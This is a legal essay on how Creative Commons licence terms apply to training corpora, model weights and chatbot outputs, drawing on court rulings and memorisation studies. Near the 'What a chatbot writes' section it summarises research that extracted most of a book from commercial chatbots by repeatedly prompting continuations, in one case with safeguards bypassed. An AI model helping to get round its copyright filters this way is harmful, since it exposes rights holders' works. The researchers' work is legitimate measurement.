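Volunteers arguably agreed to have their work used in corpora, because the terms they accepted were very broad. The 4.0 licences permit use in all media and formats "whether now known or hereafter created". Wikimedia Foundation's *License information*, a guide for people who download Wikipedia in bulk, allows use for any purpose, including commercial use, in perpetuity. An open licence is useful because nobody has to predict or approve each use. German law generally requires a written contract for uses unknown at the time, but exempts authors who give everyone a free, non-exclusive licence. Contributors who wanted a say over each use could have kept their work off openly licensed sites.

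The opposing argument is that accepting a licence in 2008 is weak evidence of what someone thought of language models. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange contributors also had to accept the site's licence or not contribute, while Flickr users could choose a non-commercial one. Many volunteers expected readers to see their work, with a credit or at least a link. Luth describes the fear of a "death spiral" in which people get Wikipedia's content elsewhere, fewer visit the site, and it loses editors and donations.

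There is little evidence about what contributors think. In a 2018 study, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should need consent. But Twitter users had not chosen an open licence, and their answers varied with the kind of study. Sarah Gilbert, who researches online communities, told the Associated Press that the "vast majority" of people do not know anyone is using their data for AI training (reported in ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*). This was an expert's impression of social media generally.

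Stack Exchange users protested for different reasons. Some objected to their work being used for AI and tried to delete or alter their answers after the OpenAI deal, and Ben's Bites reported that the site suspended accounts. The campaigners behind *Save the data dump* wanted the free copy kept open to everyone, and complained that the company was selling contributors' work to AI firms while making it harder for the contributors to get it themselves. Atwood also defended the open dump, but wanted new licence terms for AI. The anger seems to be more about who profits and who gets credit than about training itself.

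The Wikimedia Foundation takes a similar position. In 2023 it told the US Copyright Office that it supports training on Wikimedia content, but that some AI developers did not appear to comply with the credit and share-alike terms. It also encouraged developers to release their models under open licences. In November 2025 it asked AI companies to credit contributors and to get the content through its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, instead of scraping the site. However, the Foundation speaks as the site's operator, and the 2009 vote on changing the licence did not ask editors about AI.

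On copyright, the first side is right, because a licence still applies when someone uses the work in a way the licensor never imagined. The second side has a much stronger claim about voices and faces, because the law often requires specific consent, which an open licence does not supply. Withdrawing that consent is also difficult to put into effect once a model has been trained. A talk on the Data Collective's work, published in Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, acknowledged that individuals have no realistic way to remove their data from models.

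The date of a contribution also matters, because somebody who answered a programming question in 2009 had less reason to expect a company to train a model on the answer than somebody who answers one today. Stack Exchange posts and Wikipedia edits carry dates, so a corpus builder who takes this objection seriously could leave out the older ones, but would lose a great deal of the best material on both sites.

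## Is an annotated, translated or merged corpus a derivative work?

Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish their contributors' text under CC BY-SA, so a corpus builder who uses it needs to know which changes turn it into Adapted Material, the licences' term for a derivative work. The distinction makes little difference under a plain CC BY licence, because the publisher must give credit and note any changes either way. Under a ShareAlike (SA) licence, it determines which terms must apply to the builder's own contribution. Under a NoDerivatives (ND) licence, it determines whether the builder may publish the result.

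### What the 4.0 definition requires

The test in version 4.0 is whether somebody modified the original "in a manner requiring permission", which depends on national law. Creative Commons' *BY NC SA comparison chart* (2012), which explains an early draft, says the new wording was meant to tie the definition directly to the applicable law. The same corpus could therefore be Adapted Material in one country but not in another.

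Under section 2(a)(4) of the 4.0 licences, technical modifications necessary for a new medium or format never produce Adapted Material, in any jurisdiction. Courts have disagreed about whether a change of medium needs permission. In *Allposters* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that transferring the ink of a paper poster to canvas was a new reproduction, which did. Canada's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same process in *Théberge* (2002). Nobody has settled whether converting a computer file is comparable, but corpus builders don't need to resolve this for texts under 4.0 licences.

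The word "necessary" is the weak point of this rule. Extracting plain text from a PDF is necessary if the corpus is to be in plain text, but correcting the spelling or deleting paragraphs that fail a quality filter is a choice.

Copyright law also distinguishes an adaptation from a collection, such as an anthology that prints whole poems side by side. Earlier versions of the licences defined collections and exempted them from SA. The 4.0 text no longer mentions them, but Creative Commons advises that every version allows them. The compiler may choose any licence for the collection as a whole, and each work in it keeps its own licence.

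### Are traces of the original enough?

The most detailed argument that a corpus can be Adapted Material comes from two copyright scholars at the University of Amsterdam, Szkalej and Senftleben (2024), in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*. They start from the part of the definition that describes Adapted Material as "material subject to Copyright and Similar Rights". This could mean that a modified text counts only if the person who modified it added something original. A corpus cleaned and labelled by software would then never count, because software adds no human creativity.

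Szkalej and Senftleben think the phrase may only mean that the result is still subject to the original author's copyright. They rely on *Deckmyn* (2014), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a parody need not have an original character of its own, as long as it differs noticeably from the work it parodies. On their reading, a modified version is Adapted Material if it retains protected traces of the original, and the ShareAlike duty still applies even if the changes were purely mechanical.

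*Deckmyn* gives this reading only modest support, because the court was interpreting the everyday meaning of "parody" in a directive that has no phrase like the one in the licence.

Applying their test, Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that someone who publishes a curated dataset containing SA works may have to share it alike and pass the duty on to model developers. This conclusion is tentative because preparing a dataset might involve only technical modifications, in which case the dataset would not be Adapted Material. They argue that SA would matter even then, because anyone who shares the original work, in any format, must keep its licence notice and may not add restrictions, so the texts in the dataset would still be under SA.

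Szkalej and Senftleben consider the term "adapted material" irrelevant while a developer only copies and processes texts under the EU's text and data mining exceptions, unless the owner has opted out. The question therefore matters mainly to people who publish a corpus.

They also suggest that if a dataset's publisher drops the SA terms, developers who train on it may be unable to show the lawful access that the exceptions require. This seems doubtful for works under Creative Commons licences, because the original licensor offers the licence directly to everyone who receives a copy. A developer with a mislabelled copy of a CC BY-SA article can still accept the author's terms.

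### The case for treating a corpus as a collection

The guidance from Creative Commons suggests the opposite. Creative Commons says that a modification generally becomes an adaptation when it shows "sufficient new creativity to be copyrightable", as in the translation of a novel. It considers a published dataset of ShareAlike photographs likely to be a collection. For example, Creative Commons could compile photographs licensed under CC BY-SA 2.0 and license the database as a whole under CC BY, while each photograph kept its original licence. If the compiler modified a photograph, the modified version would have to be under the same terms as the original.

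The text of the ND licence supports this view. CC BY-ND 4.0 requires anyone who shares a work to indicate whether they modified it, but does not permit them to share Adapted Material. These rules make sense together only if some modified versions are not Adapted Material. A cropped photograph is probably one of them, since the guidance lists cropping and excerpting as changes that a user must note.

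Neither test works for every case. Authors control translations of their work however those are made, so the creativity test can't be right about machine translation. Taken literally, it would let a company publish a machine translation of an ND novel because the software adds no human creativity, while a human translator could not publish theirs. The traces test handles translations better, but it goes too far if it covers a corpus of unaltered articles, where every protected feature remains but nobody has modified anything.

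On both readings, SA articles in a published corpus stay under SA, so the disagreement affects only the licence on the builder's own labels, selection and packaging. A builder who wants different terms for the labels can publish them in a separate file that refers to positions in the text, such as "words 14 to 16: name of a person". This file contains no protected material from the articles and does not modify them, so it should not be Adapted Material on either reading.

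### A photograph on an atlas

In *Drauglis v. Kappa Map Group, LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether a commercial product became a derivative work by including a ShareAlike photograph. Art Drauglis had posted the photograph, "Swain's Lock", on Flickr under CC BY-SA 2.0. In 2012 Kappa, a map publisher, put it on the front cover of a street atlas of Montgomery County, Maryland. Drauglis argued that Kappa should have offered the atlas free of charge under the same licence.

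Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled for Kappa. Version 2.0 divides works that use licensed material into "collective works" and "derivative works", and SA applies only to derivative works. She found the atlas more like a collective work, because it assembled separate maps into one book with the whole photograph on the cover, and was not "based upon" the photograph. Drauglis also argued, late in the case, that cropping the picture had made the cover a derivative work. The judge saw no major deletions and considered any cropping too minor to matter. Drauglis had relied mainly on a declaration from a former member of Creative Commons' legal team, but she found the licence clear enough to apply without it.

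The decision helps anyone who publishes a corpus of whole, unaltered articles, because such a corpus resembles an atlas of separate maps. It helps less with an annotated corpus. The maps would have been the same without the photograph, but grammatical labels describe the text they accompany, so it is easier to argue that they are "based upon" it.

Version 2.0 also creates a problem for corpora made of extracts, because it defines a collective work as one that includes the licensed work "in its entirety in unmodified form". A corpus that takes one paragraph from each article does not fit that definition. The judge said that a work must be either collective or derivative, so a court that followed her strictly might treat such a corpus as derivative. Version 4.0 does not divide works into these two categories.

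The ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind other courts. The blog post *U.S. Court Correctly Interprets Creative Commons Licenses* (2016) welcomed it, while Duke University Libraries' *Defining derivatives* (2015) predicted that people would discuss and readjust the lines the judge had drawn over the next few years.

### Ten common operations

The table shows the result of each reading for a copyrighted text or recording under a 4.0 licence. "Clear" means the two readings give the same answer.

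| Operation | Adapted Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | Clear: no | The technical-modification rule covers it |
| Tokenising (cutting text into words or pieces of words) | Clear: no, if reversible | The same text in a format that a model can process |
| Sentence splitting | Disputed, probably no | The words and their order stay the same, but the line breaks may not be "necessary" |
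| Shuffling | Disputed for sentences; clear "no" for whole articles | Moving whole articles around alters none of them |
| Part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) | Disputed, probably no | They add information without rewording the text |
| Speech alignment | Disputed, probably no | Timestamps are facts, and clips are excerpts |
| Transcription | Disputed | The same words in another medium, but the transcriber makes choices |
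| Translation | Clear: yes, if a person translates | The definition lists it by name |
| Summarising | Depends on the summary | Reporting the facts in new words is free; following the text closely is not |
| Machine paraphrase | Disputed, probably yes | It changes the wording but often keeps the structure and detail |

Labels are harder to classify in the United States than the table suggests. Under the US Copyright Act, a work made up of "editorial revisions, annotations, elaborations, or other modifications" is a derivative work if those changes are original as a whole. Part-of-speech labels from software would not meet that condition. A linguist's detailed commentary on each sentence of a story might, and publishing the story with that commentary would then be much more like publishing an annotated edition.

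Some corpus makers shuffle sentences so that nobody can reconstruct the articles. A corpus that mixes sentences from thousands of articles is hard to describe as a new version of any one of them. Reordering sentences only within each article produces an altered version of that article, which would be risky to publish if the article has an ND licence. Copyright can still matter after shuffling. Creative Commons warns that excerpts too small to need a licence individually may need one together, for example when a blog post quotes many single lines of a poem.

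Alignment produces Adapted Material in one situation, when a sound recording is synchronised with moving images. Under the licences, the result is always Adapted Material, even if national law would not consider it an adaptation. Laying an interpreter's separately recorded English over video of a French speaker therefore produces Adapted Material, but matching a transcript to a debate's audio does not.

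Verbatim transcription changes the medium, but it also requires decisions about punctuation and false starts. In *Walter v Lane* (1900), the House of Lords recognised copyright in newspaper reporters' verbatim reports of a politician's speeches. Modern courts may require more creativity than that. If they don't, a careful transcript could be an adaptation under the creativity test even though it changes none of the speaker's words.

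Many developers use language models to rewrite web text into cleaner training data. Whether such a paraphrase is a derivative work depends on how closely it follows the original. If the model keeps an essay's examples, their order and its line of argument, replacing most of the words may not be enough to remove the author's protected expression. If it takes only the facts from a news report, the paraphrase probably contains nothing the licence covers. A builder who rewrites a million documents can't check each one, so it is safer to treat paraphrases of SA texts as SA and keep paraphrases of ND texts in-house.

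### FLORES

FLORES-101, a test set for machine translation, went through several of these operations. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe taking 3,001 English sentences from 842 articles and having professionals translate them into 101 languages. The sentences came from three Wikimedia projects: the news site Wikinews, the travel guide Wikivoyage, and Wikijunior, a collection of children's non-fiction. The researchers usually picked three to five consecutive sentences from each article and recorded its web address.

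Goyal and colleagues chose Wikimedia text partly for its "permissive licensing". That term usually means licences without a share-alike condition, so it fits the 993 sentences from Wikinews, which uses CC BY, but not the other 2,008, which come from projects that use CC BY-SA. The paper also describes its source as "English Wikipedia", and later papers have repeated this. Someone who relied on that description would credit the wrong website and assume that share-alike applied to the Wikinews sentences.

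Selecting the sentences was copying, not adaptation. The sentences average 21 words, and about 75 words were taken from each article. That is long enough for copyright to protect many of the extracts, especially in the EU, where 11 words can be enough. Translating protected extracts produces Adapted Material on both readings, so the published translations from Wikivoyage and Wikijunior must be under CC BY-SA. The translations from Wikinews did not have to be, but using one licence for the whole set was simpler. The translators also have copyright in their translations, so Facebook, which ran the project, could license the translations only if its contracts with the translation companies gave it the rights.

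Facebook kept back 992 of the sentences as a hidden test set. ShareAlike did not prevent this, because it applies only to what people publish and does not require them to publish anything.

The current version, FLORES+, is under CC BY-SA 4.0. WMT (2025), an annual machine translation conference, requires contributors of new translations to use that licence. Dale et al. (2025) report that WMT's 2025 project on open multilingual data accepted eight submissions, seven of which extended or revised existing datasets. A corrected translation adapts both the earlier translation and the English original, so the share-alike duty continues with each revision.

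Other groups have added layers that are harder to classify. For *FLEURS* (2022), native speakers read 2,009 of the sentences aloud in 102 languages, with up to three recordings of each. The *FLEURS* catalogue entry in VoxKitchen, a speech-data toolkit, gives the licence as CC BY 4.0. Whether the recordings could be under CC BY depends on whether reading a text aloud adapts it. Version 2.0 of the licences listed a "sound recording" among its examples of derivative works. Version 4.0 has no such list, and one could argue that a plain reading only moves the text into another medium. But the corpus also contains written transcripts of the sentences, and a CC BY label can't remove the SA condition from those.

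*Fleurs-SLU* (2025), a test of how well models understand speech, combines FLEURS with two more layers, SIB-200 and Belebele. SIB-200 sorts the sentences into seven topics. A topic label is close to a fact, and its author can license it separately if it is protected at all. Belebele reassembles the sentences into paragraphs and adds 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 passages, with the questions translated into 121 languages. A question such as "In which year did the bridge open?" takes only a fact from the passage, so the questions could probably have their own licence, while the passages printed with them remain under CC BY-SA.

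### What NoDerivatives allows a corpus builder

A lab can translate 5,000 essays licensed under CC BY-ND 4.0, have a model paraphrase them, label every word and mix the results with other data, as long as it does all of this privately.

The lab may publicly release all 5,000 essays in full, converted to plain text, in one collection with its own selection and split. It may also publish extracts. According to Creative Commons, including an unaltered excerpt in a larger work does not generally create an adaptation, and people may copy one chapter of an ND book. The exception is an excerpt combined with other material into a new version of the original, such as part of a song used in a new song.

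A builder could most easily break the licence by accident during cleaning. Removing menus and advertisements from a web page doesn't change the essay. But quality filters often delete individual paragraphs, such as short or repetitive ones, and an essay without a third of its paragraphs is an abridgement. The builder can avoid this by having the filter keep or reject whole essays, or by publishing the essays intact with a separate file that marks the paragraphs it recommends leaving out.

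The lab can't publish the translations or close paraphrases, and it should put its labels in a separate file. If it needs to do more, it can ask the authors for extra permission.

### Merging corpora and the database right

Under copyright, putting two corpora of unaltered texts into one folder produces a collection. The EU's database right has a different test, under which merging alone can produce Adapted Material.

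According to Creative Commons' *4.0/Sui generis database rights*, a record of the drafting discussions, the sui generis database right matters only if the law of a country that has the right applies to the making of the database and the user is using it in such a country. Even then, only extracting or reusing a substantial part needs permission. For example, someone using a list of donors to a cause would need permission to combine it with another list and publish the result, or to publish all the names from a large region. They would not need permission to quote one entry or to publish a report that summarises the list without reproducing its entries.

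The same distinctions apply to corpora. A researcher who quotes one sentence from a grammatically annotated corpus, or publishes a table of how often each verb occurs in it, needs no permission under the database right, but a lab that takes all the Danish sentences from a large multilingual corpus probably does need permission.

Even when a user needs permission to merge corpora, the merged database is Adapted Material only if the user has a database right of their own in it. A lab in Germany that invests heavily in checking and merging three corpora would normally acquire such a right. An SA corpus among the three could then conflict with the terms of the others, and an ND corpus would prevent the lab from publishing the merged database.

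ND can therefore be stricter for a ready-made corpus than for the works inside it. The German lab could collect 5,000 ND essays from their authors' websites and publish them together, but it could not take the same essays from a corpus whose compiler had released the database under CC BY-ND 4.0 and publish them as part of its own larger database. The drafting page says that ND forbids even private merging, but the final licence text permits it.

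The result also depends on who merges the corpora. Only people and companies based in the EU can acquire EU database rights, so a university in the United States would not acquire one by merging the same corpora. Its merged database would not be Adapted Material on the basis of database rights, and the university could publish the ND corpus alongside the others if it gave credit and left the texts unaltered.

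## Is a trained model, or what it writes, a derivative work?

A lab can merge, translate and rewrite corpora in private without triggering the ShareAlike (SA) or NoDerivatives (ND) terms of a 4.0 licence. But it usually wants to publish the model it trains on them, or offer it through a chatbot. If the model is Adapted Material, a lab that trained on CC BY-SA articles could publish it only under the same licence and could not add restrictions of its own, such as a ban on certain uses. A lab that trained on CC BY-ND articles could not publish the model.

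### What a model keeps of its training text

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which software uses to predict the next token of a text. Training compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. That is more than 200 tokens for each weight, so the model can hold only a small fraction of its training text word for word.

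A trained model does hold some of its training text. Models can reproduce exact training content when prompted, although they do not store text as a hard drive does (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They cut books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above 50%. This is a demanding standard, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. If it gave each one 30%, the probability of producing all 50 would be about one in 10<sup>26</sup>.

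By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised 4.4%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. For most books in the study, the percentage memorised was much closer to that of *Sandman Slim* than to that of Harry Potter.

Passages that occur many times in the training data are more likely to be memorised. Other websites often copy Wikipedia articles, so a well-known article is probably at more risk than a report in a regional newspaper. The method supplies 50 tokens of genuine text and reads the probabilities directly from the model, so it measures what the weights contain, which an ordinary user might never see.

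### Do share-alike terms reach the weights?

Szkalej and Senftleben argue that in most cases a trained model is not a derivative work. They divide machine learning into five stages: collecting the data, converting it, labelling it, training the model, and the finished model. Under EU law, the first four are likely to involve copying. The finished model, which they describe as a giant collection of data points and vectors, works without going back to the texts. If it contains no protected traces of a text, nobody needs the author's permission to publish it, so it isn't Adapted Material under the licence and the share-alike duties end there.

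A model derives from its training data in the everyday sense, but that alone does not make it Adapted Material. The licence defines Adapted Material as something "derived from or based upon" the original that also modifies it in a way that needs permission. A table of how often each word occurs in Wikipedia also derives from Wikipedia in the everyday sense, but no licence term applies to it.

Szkalej and Senftleben make an exception for memorised fragments, since even a short one can infringe. Two seconds of a sound recording may be enough, unless the sample has become unrecognisable. A speech model that can reproduce clips of its training recordings could therefore carry a greater risk of infringement than a text model. They think memorisation is most likely for iconic material, such as drawings of Mickey Mouse, and that a judge might require the developer to prove that the model contains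 no protected traces. They still consider memorisation too uncertain a basis for enforcing SA routinely.

They also raise the more basic question of whether creating a model is reproduction at all. It may not be if the model evokes a work the way a person imagines a picture, rather than retrieving a stored copy.

 The comparison with a person is difficult to accept, because nobody can copy a person's memory onto a thousand servers.

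Creative Commons takes a similar position in its 2025 primer, saying that the licence terms matter only if a model or its output contains protected expression from the work and the developer shares it publicly.

Some developers assume that a model may be a derivative work of everything in its training data. Creative Commons' advice for minimising risk takes this approach, and the Dutch language-model project GPT-NL keeps some licensed sources out of its data as a precaution. The assumption looks too pessimistic as a prediction of what courts will decide about a whole model, but the caution is understandable because training is expensive, developers have no reliable way to remove one source from a finished model, and a court might rule against them years after release.

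### GEMA v OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 the Munich regional court gave the clearest ruling so far that a model can contain copies. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors (Aera, *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, 2026). OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. Its GPT-4 and GPT-4o models produced recognisable versions of them in response to simple questions such as "What are the lyrics to [song title]?"

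The Munich court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025). It did not need to establish how memorisation works technically. Because nobody disputed that the model was trained on the lyrics, comparing them with the outputs was enough.

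OpenAI argued that such outputs were a "rare bug". The court found them too consistent for that, because a model reproducing memorised text often gives the correct tokens probabilities close to 100%. This fits the average token probability of 98.6% that Cooper and colleagues' standard implies.

The judgment was open to appeal, and not all lawyers agree with it. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń asks whether a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding" in a network's weights should count as reproduction. But a song stored as an MP3 file can't be perceived without software either, and the file is plainly a copy.

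The same court made that comparison in July 2026, when GEMA won on most points against the music generator Suno. The Freelance, published by a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, reports in *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) that the court likened the model to a JPEG image or an MP3, which loses some detail but keeps the work recognisable. The comparison is convincing for a song that a model reproduces reliably, but much less so for a text like *Sandman Slim*, when the model reproduces almost none of it.

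The Suno ruling also treated offering the model as communicating the songs to the public. If other courts agree, publishing a model with memorised passages would count as Sharing those passages under a Creative Commons licence. A developer who keeps the weights secret might still be Sharing the passages, because the court in the OpenAI case held that giving the public access to the chatbot made the lyrics available.

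### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result on an image generator. Getty Images, a photo agency, claimed that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It continued with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or distributing an "infringing copy" that somebody else made.

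Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so a downloadable model could in principle be one. But the model must contain a copy, or have contained one at some point. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" it had learnt in training. Stability's copying of photographs to train the model made no difference. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

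Both courts asked whether the model contained a copy. GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce the lyrics, whereas Getty had accepted that the model did not store its pictures. The courts' findings therefore conflict less than the Freelance suggests in calling them directly contradictory. A British claimant who could extract a photograph from a model would have a much better case than Getty did, though how much better depends on the appeal.

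### The Like Company opinion and the American cases

In his opinion on Like Company's dispute with Google, Advocate General Szpunar also discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copies made before and during training. This is part of his answer to the hypothetical question of whether training involves reproduction.

Even a firm ruling from the Court of Justice on that point would leave part of the licence question open. EU law has harmonised the right of reproduction but leaves the adaptation of literary works largely to national law, so national courts may have to decide whether a model adapts its training texts.

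American judges have addressed adaptation more directly. In November 2023, at an early stage of *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria called the claim that the Llama models were themselves infringing derivative works "nonsensical", because he saw no way to understand them as a recasting or adaptation of the plaintiffs' books. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another federal judge in California let artists go ahead with a claim that an image model contained copies of their work. The US Copyright Office, in a report of May 2025, thought the answer depends on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work.

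None of these courts ruled on a Creative Commons licence. In Munich, OpenAI argued that the rights holders had consented to training by making their lyrics available online, but the court found that owners need not expect training just because they put their work online. A Creative Commons licensor has given express permission, so a court would also have to decide which licence terms apply.

### Copies in a model are not necessarily adaptations

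GEMA's victory would not by itself bring a whole model under share-alike terms. Reproduction means making a copy, while adaptation means making a changed version. A model that can recite five paragraphs of a Wikipedia article contains a copy of them but is not a changed version of the article, just as an anthology that prints a poem is not a changed version of the poem.

Whether a model's output is an unchanged copy or Adapted Material matters because the duty to license under the same terms applies only to Adapted Material, and the ND licences let people Share unchanged extracts. Sharing a model's word-for-word copy of part of an ND essay would therefore have to meet the credit terms but wouldn't break the ND term.

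Models often reproduce memorised text inaccurately, however. The Munich court regarded lyrics that ChatGPT had altered by "hallucination" as adaptations under German law, and added that every adaptation also involves a reproduction.

The table shows what a lab would owe if it published a model's weights in a country where no copyright exception covered the publication.

| What the published model contains | Text under CC BY-SA 4.0 | Text under CC BY-ND 4.0 |
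|---|---|---|
| No protected expression | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exact passages | Credit and notices; no restrictions on those passages | Credit and notices; no restrictions on those passages |
| Altered but recognisable passages | Credit; the altered passages go under CC BY-SA | The lab may not publish them |
| The whole model is an adaptation | The model goes under CC BY-SA | The lab may not publish the model |

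Published decisions give some support to the second and third rows, and very little to the last. The second and third rows are awkward to apply, though. A lab can't easily list the passages its model has memorised, so it can't credit each one. For ND texts, a few altered passages could be enough to stop the lab from publishing the weights, because it can't publish them without those passages.

The EU text and data mining exception probably does not remove the problem, because it doesn't cover publication. Even if Szpunar is right that it covers training, a developer would need another justification for distributing a model that contains recognisable passages.

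The EU database right seems unlikely to turn a model into Adapted Material. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually. Model weights don't fit this definition, since no single weight corresponds to an article or a sentence. A lab may still have extracted a substantial part of a protected database to train the model, but that concerns the copying done before training.

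### What a chatbot writes

An output can infringe copyright even if the model behind it does not count as a copy, because the output itself can be compared with the original. Szkalej and Senftleben point out that the EU mining exceptions cover only the analysis that produces a model, so they do not excuse an output that is too similar to a training text. The ShareAlike terms could then apply to such an output.

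The Munich court found that 15 words from one song were enough for infringement. Because the prompts were simple and did not dictate any content, it rejected OpenAI's argument that its users were responsible. Under that reasoning, a user who pastes in an article and asks for it back could be responsible. The court also found that the exceptions for quotation and pastiche did not apply, since a model cannot pursue the purpose that either requires.

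Companies can block such outputs to some extent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found that a newer ChatGPT model, GPT-5.1, refused to reproduce one of the songs in the case and offered a summary instead. But filters vary widely. For *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial chatbots the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. With safeguards bypassed, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%. Filtering outputs also doesn't remove any copy of the work that may exist in the weights.

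Most outputs contain no protected expression from the training corpus. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, facts or style, so a chatbot can write a new article about Leiden in Wikipedia's neutral tone without creating any obligation to Wikipedia's editors. Szkalej and Senftleben say the link to the share-alike duty is broken at two points in such cases, because the model retains no protected expression and the output contains none. Close paraphrase is harder to judge, and the test is the same as for a paraphrased corpus.

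Many chatbots search the web when they receive a question, add the pages they find to the prompt and write an answer from them. Those pages may never have been in the training data, in which case whether the model is a derivative work is irrelevant. The European Copyright Society urged the Court of Justice to treat retrieval separately from next-token prediction, because retrieved text does not generally form part of the learning process.

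Like Company's case is mostly about retrieval. The company alleges that Gemini reproduced its news articles and made them available to the public several times between June 2023 and May 2024. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar advises that retrieving and reusing press articles in real time can infringe the press publishers' right in certain circumstances. He also thinks that technical copies made during retrieval may be legally relevant or free, depending on the circumstances. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the judges often follow such advice.

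Creative Commons licences are easier to apply to retrieved text than to memorised text, because the source page can be identified. If the page is under CC BY-ND, a chatbot can quote a paragraph exactly and link to it, but should not offer the public a close rewording or a translation. If the page is under CC BY-SA, a close rewording would have to carry the same licence. A company that runs the chatbot only for its own staff is probably not Sharing anything with the public, so it would have neither duty.

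### A model that recites a Wikipedia article

Suppose a German company trains a model partly on Wikipedia, under the mining exception. It offers a public chatbot and also publishes the weights, under terms that forbid commercial use. A user asks the chatbot for an article about a medieval bridge. The chatbot answers with four paragraphs from Wikipedia, word for word except for two changed sentences and a wrong date.

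The company is probably Sharing the text by showing it to a member of the public. It has to credit the source of the unchanged paragraphs, which it can do with a link to the Wikipedia article, and include a notice of the CC BY-SA licence. The two altered sentences are more likely to make the passage Adapted Material, so the company should indicate the changes and offer the passage under CC BY-SA. It can't forbid the user to reuse the text commercially. The company does not have to put its software or the chatbot's other answers under CC BY-SA.

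The company's duties when it releases the weights depend on whether a court follows the Munich or the London reasoning. On the Munich court's reasoning, the article is in the model, and the company shares it with everyone who downloads the weights. The company would have to credit Wikipedia, and its ban on commercial use could not apply to the memorised passages. On the London court's reasoning, the company would have no such duties if the model stored no copy, though the recitation is evidence that this model does store one. Neither ruling suggests that the company must release the entire model under CC BY-SA. A start-up that downloads the weights and runs its own chatbot would be in the same position as the company whenever that chatbot recites the article.

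The user has no obligations under the licence when she only reads the answer. If she posts it on her blog, she is Sharing it, so she needs to credit Wikipedia and put the altered passage, but not the rest of her blog, under CC BY-SA. If she leaves these out because she doesn't know where the text came from, she loses her permission to use it, but she regains it if she adds the credit and the licence within 30 days of finding out.

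An editor who sued the company could fairly easily prove that the output copies the article. Proving that the weights contain it would be harder, but the Munich court accepted simple prompts, matching outputs and undisputed evidence of what was in the training data as sufficient proof. An editor could collect the prompts and outputs with an ordinary account.

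## What do credit and non-commercial terms require of a model developer?

A lab that publishes a corpus of CC BY articles has to credit their authors, and a lab that publishes a model may have to do the same if the model contains recognisable passages. Giving credit is easy for one photograph on a web page but hard in practice for a few million articles. The non-commercial (NC) term is difficult because it depends on the purpose of each use, and several organisations with different purposes may handle a model between the first copy and the finished product.

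### What the credit has to contain

Under Section 3(a) of the 4.0 licences, anyone who Shares a CC BY work has to keep the creator's name, the notices and the link to the source, and say whether they changed anything. They also have to credit anyone else the licensor has designated, keep any record of earlier modifications, and name the licence and include its text or a link to it.

For a single blog post, nearly all of the required credit fits on one line: "Bridges of the Lahn" by Marta K. (link), CC BY 4.0 (link), menus removed and spelling corrected.

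The licences allow credit in any reasonable manner, including a link to the required information. A corpus publisher therefore doesn't have to print a million names on the download page, but the names should be available through the link. No court seems to have decided what is reasonable at that scale.

### Credit for millions of authors

Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) describes two difficulties with crediting sources. A developer who trains on web pages may know only the address each file came from, and one page can hold an article by one person, comments by others and pictures from a third source. A list of millions of addresses is also hard for anyone but another developer to use. For example, the language model OLMo 2 was trained on about 3.2 billion documents, so a list with one 100-character line for each would take up more than 300 gigabytes.

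Author names are sometimes missing from a corpus because the developer removed them. Software that reduces web pages to plain text often deletes bylines and footers, where authors put their names and licence notices. The duty to keep a name applies only if the licensor supplied it, but that doesn't excuse a developer who deleted it.

The easiest way to give credit is to link to the dataset, which Creative Commons suggests for training, with LAION as an example. How well this credits the creators depends on what the dataset records. LAION published image addresses and descriptions, and an image file often doesn't name the photographer, so a link that properly cites LAION still gives the photographers poor credit.

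Some corpora record the credit for each file. *MUSAN* (2015), a collection of about 109 hours of speech, music and noise, has a licence file in each subdirectory. A music entry may give the filename, title, artist, source address and a licence summary. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (2022) lists the licence of every clip taken from Freesound, a site where people share recordings. A company could use that list to remove the 63,693 clips under CC BY-NC and keep the other 479,283. Per-file records also let a publisher remove one person's name on request.

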